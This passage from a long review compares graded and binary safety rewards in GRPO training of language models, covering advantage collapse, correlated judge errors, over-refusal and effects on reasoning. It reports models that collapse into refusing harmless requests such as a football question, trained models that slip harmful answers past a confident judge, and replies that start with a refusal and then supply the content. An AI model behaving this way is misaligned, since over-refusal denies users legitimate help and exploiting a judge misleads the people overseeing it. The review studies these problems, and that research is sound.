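| Seven earn 1, one earns 0 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 for the seven, −2.65 for the one |
| Four earn 1, four earn 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 and −1 |
| 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and so on up to 0.97 | 0.935 | 0.023 | Evenly spaced from −1.53 to +1.53 |
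| 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and so on up to 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.229 | Evenly spaced from −1.53 to +1.53 |

The model learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same score, as in the earlier example of eight full answers. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that this happened in 28 to 45 percent of training batches when models were trained on mathematics with binary rewards. Runs in which it was common early on tended to end with lower accuracy.

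In the second group, the single bad answer gets a strong push down and the seven good ones each get a slight push up. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) gives the general formula for binary rewards. If a share *a* of the answers earns 1, those answers each have an advantage of √((1 − *a*)/*a*), and the others each have an advantage of −√(*a*/(1 − *a*)).

Unanimous groups become more common as a model gets safer. Bay and Yearick (2026) calculate in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that if each answer earns 1 with probability *a* and 0 otherwise, all *G* answers in a group get the same reward with probability *a*^*G* + (1 − *a*)^*G*. If a model answers a prompt harmfully one time in fifty, a group of eight answers will be unanimous 85 percent of the time. For a group of 64 the figure is 27 percent, but generating the answers takes eight times as much computation. Groups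 are also usually unanimous on prompts that the model almost always answers harmfully, so a binary reward rarely gives the model anything to learn from the prompts that most need correcting.

A graded reward avoids most of these ties. Suppose the fourth row shows eight answers, each scored as one minus its probability of harm, and all eight probabilities are below one half. A yes-or-no verdict with a cutoff at one half would give every answer a reward of 1, while the graded scores would still rank them.

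Finer scores have also helped outside safety. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) trained a small Qwen model with GRPO, rewarding each answer with the log probability that a stronger model would take it for its own. This reward beat a correct-or-incorrect mark from an automatic checker on two of four subjects, which the paper attributes to partial credit for answers that were wrong but close. The two rewards came from different sources, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a finer score.

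### What dividing by the spread does

The last two rows of the table have the same advantages, although the rewards in one are spread ten times as widely as in the other. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gaps and keeps only their relative spacing. He and colleagues show that in any group whose rewards are not all equal, the squared advantages add up to the number of answers, apart from a tiny correction. In the seven-to-one group, the seven good answers together contribute 1 to the total of 8, and the bad answer contributes 7.

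In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the binary reward's signals were sparse but not larger than the graded reward's, because the training software divided each group's rewards by their standard deviation. This contradicts part of their explanation for their results, which is that binary rewards give "sparse, large signals", leaving most groups with no signal and the rest with an oversized one. As evidence, they report that early in training the standard deviation within groups that had a signal was about 0.41 for the binary reward and 0.06 for the graded one, but the software removed that difference before the rewards were used to update the model.

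The claim would be right if the program skipped the division or divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch, both of which Hugging Face offers as options. It may also be right in a weaker sense. About 13 of the 32 prompts at each step were harmful. At the rates Lee and colleagues report, only about one of those 13 groups had a signal under the binary reward, compared with three or four under the graded one. Their optimiser, AdamW, scales each update by the size of recent ones, so an update doesn't shrink in proportion when fewer groups contribute. A single group could then determine most of what the model learned about harmful prompts at that step.

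The division also has a drawback for graded rewards, because it magnifies noise. According to *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), when the answers to a prompt are almost equally good, the gaps between their scores are mostly noise, and the division gives those gaps as much influence as real differences. Removing the division from a run with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a noisy reward model raised the trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, from 57.0 to 61.2 percent. Removing it made little difference in mathematics, where the rewards were binary and free of noise.

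Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, describe a similar risk for models that recommend films, books and music. With binary rewards and groups of eight, the standard deviation is between 0.33 and 0.5 when the rewards differ, so dividing by it changes the relative scale of groups by a factor of at most 1.51. With fractional rewards, the division can make one person's vote count as much as a unanimous vote of forty, though they describe this as a worst case. One of their runs with fractional rewards diverged after about 850 steps. Another, on a different model and with tighter control of answer length, did as well as the binary reward.

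For a safety judge, the risk is greatest when every answer is already a good refusal. Eight refusals with rewards from 0.990 to 0.997 would get almost the same advantages as those in the last row of the table, so if their order depends on quirks of wording, the model learns those quirks.

Developers can also train on groups whose answers all received the same verdict without using a graded reward. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) assigns every correct answer an advantage of +1 and every incorrect one −1, whatever the rest of the group earned, so eight harmful answers would all become less likely. Adding a safe reference answer to the group has a similar effect. Lee and colleagues used neither method, so they compared a graded reward with an ordinary binary reward rather than the best one available.

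### One judge, two rewards

The direct comparison trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct twice with each reward, changing only the random seed between runs. Under the binary reward, 92 percent of the groups for harmful prompts had no signal in each run because all their responses tied. Under the graded reward, 75 percent had no signal in the first run and 70 percent in the second. Llama already refused most harmful prompts, and eight copies of the same stock refusal probably got the same graded score, so the model had little left to learn from those groups.

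The binary reward also gave no training signal in groups that contained many of the unsafe answers. In the first binary-reward run, Qwen3Guard, an open safety classifier that did not affect the reward, labelled about 17 percent of answers to harmful prompts as unsafe, both in the first 50 steps and in the second half of training. Only about 8 percent of the answers were in groups whose eight answers did not all earn the same reward. Unless the unsafe rate dipped in between, at least half of the answers labelled unsafe must have come from groups with no signal. With the graded reward and the same seed, the unsafe share fell from 10.3 to 3.0 percent.

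The table shows results on held-out benchmarks, in percent. Lower is better except in the last row, where 50 would mean the trained model's answers were as good as the original's.

| | Before training | Graded, run 1 | Graded, run 2 | Binary, run 1 | Binary, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench attack success, step 100 | 28.7 | 16.3 | 3.3 | 30.7 | 18.3 |
| HarmBench attack success, step 200 | | 3.7 | 1.3 | 23.0 | 7.0 |
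| HarmBench attack success, step 300 | | 4.0 | 15.3 | 16.3 | 16.7 |
| XSTest safe prompts refused, step 300 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| OR-Bench hard prompts refused, step 300 | 28.7 | 25.6 | 15.7 | 9.0 | 24.0 |
| AlpacaEval wins against the original model, step 300 | 50 | 22.7 | 34.1 | 27.5 | 33.9 |

The graded reward had the lower attack success rate at every checkpoint in both pairs of runs. At the end of the second pair, however, about 46 of 300 attacks succeeded with the graded reward and 50 with the binary reward, a difference that could easily be chance. The rate in that graded run had risen from 1.3 to 15.3 percent over the last 100 steps. Lee and colleagues point out that checkpoints of one run often differ more than the kinds of reward do, and they recommend evaluating several. The direction of the effect is consistent, but two runs per reward give little information about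 its size.

The comparison is also confounded. The binary version used a binary reward only for harmful prompts. On the other 60 percent of prompts, both versions used a graded reward for not refusing. Most of the harmful groups gave no training signal in the binary runs, which shifted those runs towards compliance, and they refused fewer of the safe XSTest prompts. Some of the safety gap may come from this shift, which a developer could partly correct by adding more harmful prompts.

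### Harm that the judge passes

Lee and colleagues also counted answers to harmful prompts that Qwen3Guard rated unsafe but Jev rated safe with at least 93 percent confidence. They compared the first 50 steps with the second half of training. The table gives the counts as a percentage of all answers to harmful prompts.

| Reward | First 50 steps | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Graded, run 1 | 1.48 | 0.54 |
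| Graded, run 2 | 1.74 | 1.30 |
| Binary, run 1 | 2.41 | 3.93 |
| Binary, run 2 | 2.00 | 3.74 |

The amount fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, including runs on a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and runs with different training settings. The fall was statistically significant in seven of them. The amount rose significantly in both binary runs. HarmBench alone would not have revealed the rise, since both binary runs ended with a lower attack success rate than the original model.

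One possible reason is that the binary reward gives 1 both to an answer with a 6 percent probability of harm and to one with a 0.1 percent probability, so training does not favor the second. The graded reward scores the second slightly higher, and the division can turn that small difference into a strong incentive. The division also magnifies noise, but it may help to remove harm to which Jev assigns only a low probability.

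Even under the graded reward, the remaining harm became harder to detect because training was slower to remove the harm that Jev missed than the harm it caught. In the second graded run, the share of remaining harmful answers that Jev confidently passed rose from 12.5 to 32.1 percent.

Human reviewers considered much less of this kind of material harmful. Two annotators labelled 200 answers from the last 50 steps of two other graded runs. These included 60 answers that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had labelled unsafe or controversial. The final human label was "harmful" for 13.3 percent of those 60. The annotators agreed poorly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed most on the answers that Qwen3Guard had flagged.

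The audit did not cover the binary runs, so the only evidence that the judge confidently passed more harmful answers in those runs is other models' labels. In a post hoc breakdown, the rise was significant only on medical and mental-health prompts, which made up about a tenth of the harmful prompts. A second reference model, gpt-oss-120b, found no significant change on those prompts, although its overall figures also rose in both binary runs. The binary reward probably let through more borderline answers, but these data can't establish that it let through more serious harm.

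A graded score doesn't guarantee a better outcome with every judge. When Lee and colleagues used the probabilities of WildGuard, an open classifier, as the reward, the rate of harmful answers that WildGuard confidently passed rose from 0.95 to 2.01 percent in one run, based on labels from gpt-oss-120b. Most of the answers behind this rise opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for.

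### Helpfulness and over-refusal

Both the graded and the binary reward made Llama a worse assistant. The original model's answers beat the trained model's in about two thirds or more of the AlpacaEval comparisons. On ordinary instructions, the basic reward only required the model not to refuse. The model's answers averaged 444 tokens (words or parts of words) before training, and 183 and 283 tokens at the end of the graded runs.

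To restore helpfulness, the researchers had Jev rate it on a five-level scale and added the rating to the reward for non-harmful prompts. The trained Llama model then won 59.4 and 53.2 percent of comparisons with the original, and its final attack success rates were 1.7 and 3.3 percent. The same change restored much of Qwen's lost helpfulness, but the trained model still lost to the original slightly more often than it won.

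Qwen's safety gains also came with more needless refusals. It refused 17.9 percent of the hard OR-Bench prompts before training, and 47.8 and 76.9 percent after training with two different seeds on the graded reward. With the helpfulness rating, it refused 70.2 and 26.6 percent, so the rates varied widely between seeds. Lee and colleagues list over-refusal on borderline prompts as an open problem.

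They did not run the binary version of Jev's reward on Qwen, but they did run a different binary reward, based on yes-or-no verdicts from gpt-4o-mini on the harmful prompts. The Qwen models trained with it refused 19.2 and 15.5 percent of OR-Bench prompts, about as many as the original, but HarmBench attacks succeeded 17.0 and 19.7 percent of the time, compared with 5.3 and 4.7 percent under the graded reward. The graded reward made Qwen safer but also made it refuse more, and the results don't show whether its trade-off was better.

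On Llama, the two runs that used gpt-4o-mini's binary verdicts ended with attack success rates of 6.0 and 7.7 percent, a lower average than with the plain graded reward. But one of them had a rate of 73.0 percent at step 100. Training with a different binary judge can evidently produce a low final rate, though the training is perhaps less stable.

### Judges share their mistakes

A graded score can reflect a judge's uncertainty, but it can't correct the judge's confident mistakes. If Jev gives a harmful answer a 1 percent probability of harm, the answer earns 0.99 under the graded reward and 1 under the binary one. Before training, Lee and colleagues tested Jev on 267 responses that people had labelled harmful, and it confidently rated 30 of them harmless. It never confidently rated a harmless response harmful, so its confident errors would always favour harmful answers.

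Adding a second judge helps less than it would if judges made independent errors. Two open classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, missed 15 and 16 of the same 30 responses, where independent errors would have produced about three shared misses. The audit of the trained Llama models found ten answers that people had labelled harmful and Jev had confidently passed. Of these, gpt-4o-mini caught none, and the newer gpt-5.6-sol and claude-opus-5.5 both caught the same one. Ten cases is a small sample, and none was labelled harmful by both annotators, so some of these shared mistakes may come from disputable labels.

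Other researchers found similar overlap. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, report that language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors when both graded against a rubric, even at high reasoning effort. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better answer in 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The three were right 71 percent of the time on average, and the correlation between their errors was 0.60. The number of independent judges that carry the same information is

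*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* the average correlation of their errors. For these three judges it comes to about 1.4. Their majority vote was right 68 percent of the time, slightly less often than the average single judge.

Larger graders made rule-based rewards more accurate, but these results suggest that more capable judges will still share some errors. The same three judges were 92 percent accurate on a general benchmark, yet their errors were still strongly correlated. Mixing judges of different strength gave more independent evidence. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier judges with five weaker open ones, the majority was right on 71 percent of the safety pairs. The people who labelled the data for Lee and colleagues also disagreed often, so many borderline cases may have no settled answer for a better judge to find.

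### Probability is not severity

A judge's probability that an answer is harmful could rise with the severity of the harm, even though it isn't meant to measure severity. *BingoGuard* (2025) tested this in safety classifiers, using unsafe answers that people had sorted into four severity levels. The average probability of "unsafe" did not rise steadily with severity for either Llama Guard 3 or MD-Judge. Llama Guard 3 averaged above 0.9 at every level, so it rated the mildest answers about as likely to be unsafe as the worst.

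GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so the order within each group matters most. Among 279 prompts with several answers of different severity, ranking the answers by the classifier's probability of "unsafe" contradicted their ranking by severity for 56 prompts with Llama Guard 3, 70 with MD-Judge and 80 with BingoGuard's own classifier, which had learned to predict severity as a separate task. A reward based on these probabilities would sometimes train a model towards the more dangerous of two unsafe answers, and GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can make a small error of this kind count as much as a large one.

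Jev may do better, since Lee and colleagues found its probabilities better calibrated than those of Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. If a judge is well calibrated, about 70 percent of the answers it gives a harm probability of 0.7 are harmful, but those answers aren't necessarily more damaging than answers it gives 0.5.

A reward based on severity looks feasible. With written guidelines, *BingoGuard*'s annotators agreed moderately well on severity levels (Fleiss kappa 0.53). However, Lee and colleagues compared only a probability with a yes-or-no cut and did not train on three- or five-level scores. With a few well-defined levels, two equally good refusals would tie, so the division would have less noise to magnify. But every answer would also tie in more groups, and the existing runs can't show where the best balance lies.

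## What keeps safety training from causing needless refusals and weaker reasoning?

In the runs by Lee and colleagues, 60 percent of the prompts were not harmful. A developer who copied their graded reward but trained only on harmful prompts could end up with a model that refuses almost everything. Kim and colleagues ran into this problem while developing TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety) and solved it mainly by adding other prompts. Some of the gains that developers credit to graded rewards may therefore come from the prompts or other parts of the training.

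### A graded reward that taught refusal

TARS starts from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model that doesn't reason before answering. A short supervised stage teaches it to reason, and reinforcement learning then uses three scores. For a harmful prompt, OpenAI's Moderation API rates the final answer from 0 to 1 for each of several kinds of harm, such as harassment and violence. If *m* is the highest of these ratings, then

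safety reward = 1 if *m* < 0.1, otherwise 1 − *m*

The cut-off at 0.1 leaves the model some freedom to explore. For a harmless prompt, the general-purpose reward model GRM scores how well the answer does the task, and a formula maps that score to the range from 0 to 1. The third score is 1 if the reasoning is between the correct markers and 0 if it isn't, and it multiplies whichever of the other two applies. Suppose the API rates an answer to a harmful prompt 0.02 for hate and 0.35 for violence. The answer gets a reward of 0.65, or 0 if the format is wrong.

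In early runs, Kim and colleagues used only harmful prompts and the safety reward. The reward quickly reached its maximum, the answers became much shorter, and the model began to refuse harmless requests. When they asked one of these models how to shoot a goal in football, it focused on the risk of injuring another player and decided to be cautious. It offered to talk about the rules of the game but gave no instructions.

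The intermediate values in the graded reward didn't prevent a collapse into refusal because a score that measures only harm gives full marks to a refusal or an empty answer. It also gives full marks to a reply that cocktails are sweet when the question was about Molotov cocktails. Eight such answers all get the same score, so training doesn't favor a considerate one over a curt one. OpenAI's first model trained on human safety data had also collapsed into refusal, though for a different reason.

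Under the harmful-only reward, the model's reasoning shrank to the shortest length it had seen in the supervised examples. When some of those examples contained no reasoning, the trained model skipped reasoning too and refused the football question in one line. The researchers removed those examples for the final version.

### Adding harmless and ambiguous prompts

To stop the collapse, Kim and colleagues mixed in harmless prompts and rewarded the answers to them with GRM's score. They kept the total at 2,000 prompts and varied the harmful share from 10 to 90 percent. At 50 percent, the set has 1,000 harmful prompts, 500 ordinary instructions and 500 ambiguous prompts that look suspicious but are harmless, taken from the easier part of OR-Bench. Raising the harmful share made the model safer, but also made it refuse more of XSTest's safe questions and reason more briefly. Mu and colleagues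 had seen a similar trade-off with rule-based rewards when they raised the ratio of hard-refusal prompts.

The model trained on the even mixture answered the football question at length but gave poor advice, warning that referees penalise shots aimed at the back of the net. The researchers' compliance test measures only whether the model refused, so a lower refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean better answers, especially from such a small model.

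At harmful shares of 50, 70 and 90 percent, models trained with ambiguous prompts refused fewer XSTest questions than models trained without them and were about as safe. Ambiguous prompts lower *p*, the share of "refuse" labels among prompts that look alike, more than ordinary instructions can, because the model can easily tell an ordinary question about souvenirs from a harmful one about weapons.

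Leaving out the reasoning while keeping the same reward models worsened the balance between safety and refusals at every mixture. A heavier supervised stage, with twice as many passes through the data and about three times the learning rate, also worsened the balance. It made the model's answers less varied, so reinforcement learning had fewer alternatives to choose from.

A model can learn to over-refuse from training that uses no reward. *Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds a training stage before a base model learns to follow instructions. The model writes structured notes and worked reasoning for unsafe and ordinary prompts, a judge filters this text, and the model trains on what passes. The paper varies the share of unsafe prompts on Qwen3-4B while keeping the amount of data fixed. The model remained easy to attack when it trained only on ordinary prompts. With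 only unsafe prompts, no attack succeeded, but over-refusal rose sharply and general ability fell. An unsafe share of 25 percent gave the best balance.

*ThinkSafe* reports an even more extreme case from a supervised training method called DirectRefusal, which puts the same thought before each refusal of a harmful prompt and trains the model on the result. Qwen3-0.6B refused 5.2 percent of XSTest's safe questions before this training and 83.6 percent after. So the collapse can happen whenever refusing is nearly always the right answer in the training data, with or without reinforcement learning and whether a score is binary or graded.

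### Paying for compliance

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, explicitly reward the model for complying with requests. They were responding to methods that train models on reasoning full of safety rules. One model trained this way refused to explain how to beat one's wife at checkers because it matched the question to a rule about harassment and discrimination. In their method, the model decides when to use a tool that looks up rules in a 107-rule document.

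The Qwen3Guard classifier judges whether each answer is safe and whether it complies. The reward then depends on whether the prompt is harmful or only sensitive, meaning harmless but alarming in appearance. The program subtracts points for faulty use of the tool, and an answer that pretends to have looked up a rule earns nothing. Without those deductions, the published formula gives these rewards:

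| Answer | Harmful prompt | Sensitive but harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and complies | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Safe but refuses | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Unsafe and complies | 0 | 1.0 |

The graded reward in the right-hand column behaves like a binary refusal reward in most groups. If four answers to a sensitive prompt comply safely and four refuse, GRPO gives them advantages of +1 and −1, just as it would for rewards of 1 and 0. The half point for a safe refusal matters only if the group also contains an unsafe answer, which then ranks above the refusal. This should rarely do harm, because few answers to harmless prompts are unsafe. If the intermediate values seldom affect training, they can't be the reason this reward works better.

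Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Before training, the models averaged 66 to 74 percent safe answers across five safety benchmarks and refused 5 to 6 percent of harmless prompts. A supervised stage raised the share of safe answers to at least 96 percent, but it also raised refusals of harmless prompts to 15 to 17 percent. Reinforcement learning then cut those refusals to 4 to 6 percent and raised the share of safe answers to about 99 percent.

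Part of this improvement may come from similarity between the training and test prompts. The researchers drew their sensitive training prompts from OR-Bench and included OR-Bench's hard prompts among the five over-refusal tests. On the 4-billion model, refusals of the hard prompts fell from 47 to 6 percent during reinforcement learning, which accounts for about four fifths of the improvement in the average. Refusals on XSTest fell from 13.6 to 7.6 percent, which is still a useful gain.

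The reward also wasn't enough by itself. The researchers trained another set of models with reinforcement learning only, using the same prompts and nearly the same reward but no supervised stage and no tool. These models were more than 10 percentage points less safe at all three sizes. The training mixture contained about five sensitive prompts for every two harmful ones. The researchers didn't test other mixtures or remove the credit for compliance, so we can't tell from these results whether the mixture or the credit kept refusals low.

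The trained model tended to look up rules more often than necessary, so they tested subtracting 0.1 from the reward whenever it did so for a sensitive prompt. Within 50 steps, the model had stopped looking up rules for those prompts altogether. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group, which probably magnified the penalty when every answer in a group was safe and complied, since the 0.1 was then the only difference between their rewards.

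### When every answer in the group is harmful

Training can fail by making the model refuse everything, but it can also leave the model answering harmful prompts because none of its answers is good enough to reinforce. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* describes a preliminary run with a binary safety reward in which about half of the groups of eight answers were entirely unsafe. All the answers in such a group got the same score, so the model learned nothing from them.

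If the training program also pays a small bonus for variety, as some versions of GRPO do, things can get slightly worse. In a tied group, only this bonus and the penalty for drifting away from the original model still affect the outcome. The paper proves that, among equally unsafe answers, the probability of each then tends towards a value proportional to its original probability raised to the power

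*α* = drift weight / (drift weight + variety weight)

If the two weights are equal, *α* is one half, and an unsafe answer that was 81 times as likely as another becomes only 9 times as likely. The answers stay unsafe but become more varied, as the researchers observed on difficult prompts. Without the bonus, *α* is 1 and the model does not change.

A graded reward would break most of these ties, but when all eight answers are harmful, GRPO would make the least harmful one more likely. This could gradually lead the model to safer answers if the score tracks harm well, but it doesn't show the model what a safe answer looks like.

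The paper's method, Beacon, therefore adds a prewritten safe answer for every harmful prompt. Alongside the GRPO update, it trains the model to make this answer and its reasoning more probable, as in supervised fine-tuning. On Qwen3-8B, adding this step raised the share of safe answers to harmful training prompts from 24 to 50 percent. The researchers also tried three published remedies for tied groups that don't supply a safe answer. Plain GRPO had an average error of 15.5 percent over three tests of harmful answers and one of over-refusal. The three remedies did slightly worse, at 16.1 to 16.5 percent, while the full Beacon method had an error of 1.9 percent. Breaking the ties doesn't seem to help much unless the model also gets a safe answer to learn from.

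Beacon is therefore partly supervised training, and its gains over plain GRPO can't all count as gains from a better reward.

### Same prompts, different reward

To find out what the reward contributes, researchers have to change it while keeping the prompts the same. Kim and colleagues came close to doing this with TARS. They replaced the Moderation API's harm score with GRM, the general preference model, so that GRM scored the answers to harmful prompts as well. This also prevented the collapse, and the resulting models lay close to the same trade-off curve between safety and refusals as models trained on a mixture of prompts. Combining GRM with an even mixture of prompts moved the models along an equivalent curve.

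A score that rewards useful answers can thus partly replace harmless prompts. The researchers nevertheless chose the mixture with separate scores, because varying the share of harmful prompts let them produce a wider range of models, including very safe ones that refuse more. Both scores have intermediate values, so this comparison is about what the score measures, not how finely.

*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* reports a more controlled test of the reward for harmless prompts. Beacon scores answers to harmful prompts for safety alone. For harmless prompts, it uses the lower of the safety score and the average of the safety, utility and honesty scores. When the researchers removed this separate rule on Qwen3-8B and kept the training data the same, the model refused 7.8 percent of XSTest's safe questions, compared with 1.2 percent under the full method. Removing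 instead a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour on harmless prompts raised refusals to 6.6 percent.

These figures need some caution because the table's safety averages can't all follow the same definition. For the full method, the average is the mean of three harm rates and the XSTest refusal rate. Another row has an average of 2.36 and a refusal rate of 14.4, which would by itself bring the mean of those four rates to at least 3.6. The direction of the effect is still plausible, because a safety score alone doesn't discourage refusals.

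Kim and Kumar kept the prompts, reward models and starting model the same and changed which part of the text each score applies to. Their method, SEAR, is meant to make reasoning more useful for deciding ambiguous cases. They had tested four open models on 1,000 harmful prompts and found that the models' reasoning rarely considered anything harmful, but when it did, the final answer tended to be harmful too. They concluded that much safety reasoning only justifies a decision the model has already made, and that a model should be able to think through a harmful reading of a request and still answer safely.

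On harmful prompts, SEAR therefore rewards the reasoning for being harmful, up to a cap of 0.3, and the answer for being safe. The simplest way to do this is to add the two scores and apply the total to everything the model wrote. The example below uses invented scores to show the problem with this.

| Answer | Harm in the reasoning (maximum 0.3) | Safety of the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
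| A: explores, then answers safely | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| B: never explores, answers safely | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C: explores, then answers unsafely | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The average total is 1.0, so training on the total makes all of C less likely, including the exploration that SEAR is supposed to encourage, and does not change the likelihood of B. SEAR compares reasoning scores and answer scores separately. A and C have above-average reasoning scores, so their reasoning becomes more likely and B's becomes less likely. A and B have above-average answer scores, so their answers become more likely and C's becomes less likely.

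Training on the total score also caused problems in practice. The answers soon became about as safe as the safety score could measure, after which the reasoning score dominated and the reasoning became increasingly harmful. The harmful reasoning spread to harmless prompts, where it made the answers less helpful. Skipping answers that already had full marks for safety caused the opposite problem, and the reasoning became less harmful during training. SEAR's separate scores avoided both problems, although it also skips updates on answers whose safety score equals the group's average.

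Kim and Kumar then compared three rewards on resistance to attacks and compliance with harmless prompts that look dangerous, combining the two rates into a quadratic mean. The result was 0.892 for a reward based only on the safety of the answer, 0.910 for the total, and 0.930 for separate scores. The quadratic mean is lenient, since a model that refused everything would still get √((1² + 0²)/2), or about 0.71. Kim and Kumar also merged four training runs into one model for each reward, which makes the comparison steadier but leaves no measure of variation between runs. The advantage of separate scores is consistent with the training curves, but its size is uncertain.

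SEAR has a drawback that these benchmarks don't measure. In one published example, the model's reasoning works through how to threaten a blackmail victim before the model refuses. Users would see this if the developer showed them the reasoning, and anyone running an open model could read it. The reward for Qwen3-4B in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* instead treats an answer as unsafe if its reasoning is unsafe. SEAR's extra exploration does seem to make the model more robust when an attacker writes the first few harmful sentences of its reasoning. On one set of harmful prompts, its answers scored 0.901 for safety, against 0.869 with the answer-only reward and 0.610 for Qwen3-1.7B.

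None of these experiments trained a yes-or-no version of its graded reward for comparison. They changed what the score measures or where it applies. Lee and colleagues did change only the form of the reward, but they used a single mixture of prompts, so it is unclear whether a finer score would still help with many more harmful prompts or many more ambiguous ones. The choice of prompts has had a larger and more consistent effect on needless refusals than the form of the score.

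### Reasoning scores before and after

Safety training can also make a model worse at mathematics and science. The next table, from *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, gives the average accuracy in percent on four tests: AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science). Brackets show the percentage of safe XSTest questions that the model refused.

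| Model | Before safety training | DirectRefusal | *ThinkSafe* | Plain GRPO | Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.5 (0.8) | 74.3 (32.0) | 77.2 (2.8) | 75.7 (0.8) | 78.0 (1.2) |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.1 (0.4) | 78.0 (37.6) | 78.4 (1.2) | 78.1 (2.0) | 80.6 (1.2) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 69.2 (1.2) | 67.6 (43.6) | 69.6 (0.4) | 67.5 (6.4) | 70.5 (0.4) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 67.7 (0.4) | 62.9 (50.0) | 67.6 (1.6) | 63.3 (25.6) | 67.9 (0.4) |

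Plain GRPO harmed the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model most. Its accuracy fell by more than four points, and its rate of needless refusals rose from almost zero to one in four. Qwen3-4B had neither problem. The effect evidently depends heavily on the starting model, so a developer can't assume that a training method that worked on one model will be harmless on another.

Needless refusals and weaker reasoning can also occur separately. After DirectRefusal training, Qwen3-8B refused more than a third of XSTest's safe questions, but its average accuracy rose. The refused questions have little in common with those used to measure accuracy, and a model can learn to refuse questions with alarming words without getting worse at algebra.

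The reasoning gains on Qwen3-8B are probably overstated. The original model scored 50.7 percent on GPQA, lower than the smaller Qwen3-4B, while every safety-trained version scored at least seven points higher. One of those versions used SafePath, which trains only a short opening phrase about safety and could hardly teach graduate-level science. The original model's score was therefore probably too low for some reason unrelated to safety. GPQA accounts for nearly all of ThinkSafe's average gain on this model and more than half of Beacon's. On the two DeepSeek models, Beacon gained 1.3 and 0.3 points, so it is safer to say that Beacon preserved reasoning than that it improved it.

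ThinkSafe trains a model on its own responses instead of using a reward. For harmful prompts, it tells the model that the prompt is harmful and to refuse, then collects the reasoning and refusal the model writes. For harmless prompts, it collects the model's ordinary answers. A safety classifier removes unsafe responses, and the model trains on the rest without the added instruction. On Qwen3-4B, this cut harmful answers on HarmBench from 38.2 to 9.6 percent.

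The model keeps its reasoning ability because the training text resembles what it already writes. *ThinkSafe* tested this by swapping data between two models of similar size from different families. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of average accuracy when it trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B. Removing the reasoning from the refusals also left the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model about 3.5 points below the full method. Both results fit the earlier finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that training on a model's own answers protects its existing skills.

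Reinforcement learning should have the same protection. The ThinkSafe paper compares its method with GRPO using a graded safety reward on Qwen3-0.6B. Average accuracy was 45.0 percent before training, 45.7 after GRPO and 44.0 after ThinkSafe, so GRPO did not measurably reduce accuracy. However, ThinkSafe had a lower average error across harmful prompts and needless refusals, at 29.7 percent against 37.0 for GRPO, and took about three hours in total instead of 21.

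The other methods had mixed effects on reasoning. TARS scored slightly above its starting model on GPQA and MATH-500 and slightly below it on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. Wang and colleagues reported no general gain. Averaged over five tests, their trained models scored 1.1 to 2.5 points below untrained models with the same rule-lookup tool. On the smallest model, plain GRPO averaged 76.5, while their own version, which discourages the model from looking up rules by habit, averaged 79.1. Some of the lost ability may therefore come from that habit and not from the safety score. Mu and colleagues also found at most a small loss with rule-based rewards.

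Zhao and colleagues report the largest gains. Their training raised Qwen3-4B's average score on general tests from 47.6 to 73.1 percent and cut the rate of successful attacks from 34.1 to 6.6 percent. But they started with a base model that hadn't learned to follow instructions, and most of the training data was ordinary tasks. The rise in general ability shows that the safety data did not hinder learning, but it is not evidence that the safety data made the model more capable.

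The researchers' later experiment with GRPO is more useful for judging how safety training affects general ability. They trained the same models on 5,000 prompts, using either an even mix of safety and general prompts or only general prompts with no safety reward. On Qwen3-4B, general ability was about the same either way. Leaving out the safety prompts and their reward lowered safety by 13.2 points when training started from an ordinary base model, but by only 1.4 points when the model had already gone through the researchers' safety training. Because the experiment removed the prompts and the reward together, it doesn't show which removal caused the ordinary model's drop in safety.

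## Are partial answers to dual-use requests safe?

The main objection to graded rewards is that they reward partial help, which may already be too much. A refusal gives someone with bad intentions nothing, but a model trained to find the most useful answer the rules allow will keep looking for something to offer. It will sometimes misjudge how useful that is to the person asking, as may have happened on malicious illicit prompts in OpenAI's controlled comparison. On dual-use prompts, where safe completions are supposed to help most, the strength of the objection depends on how much a partial answer gives away.

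### One task with three intents

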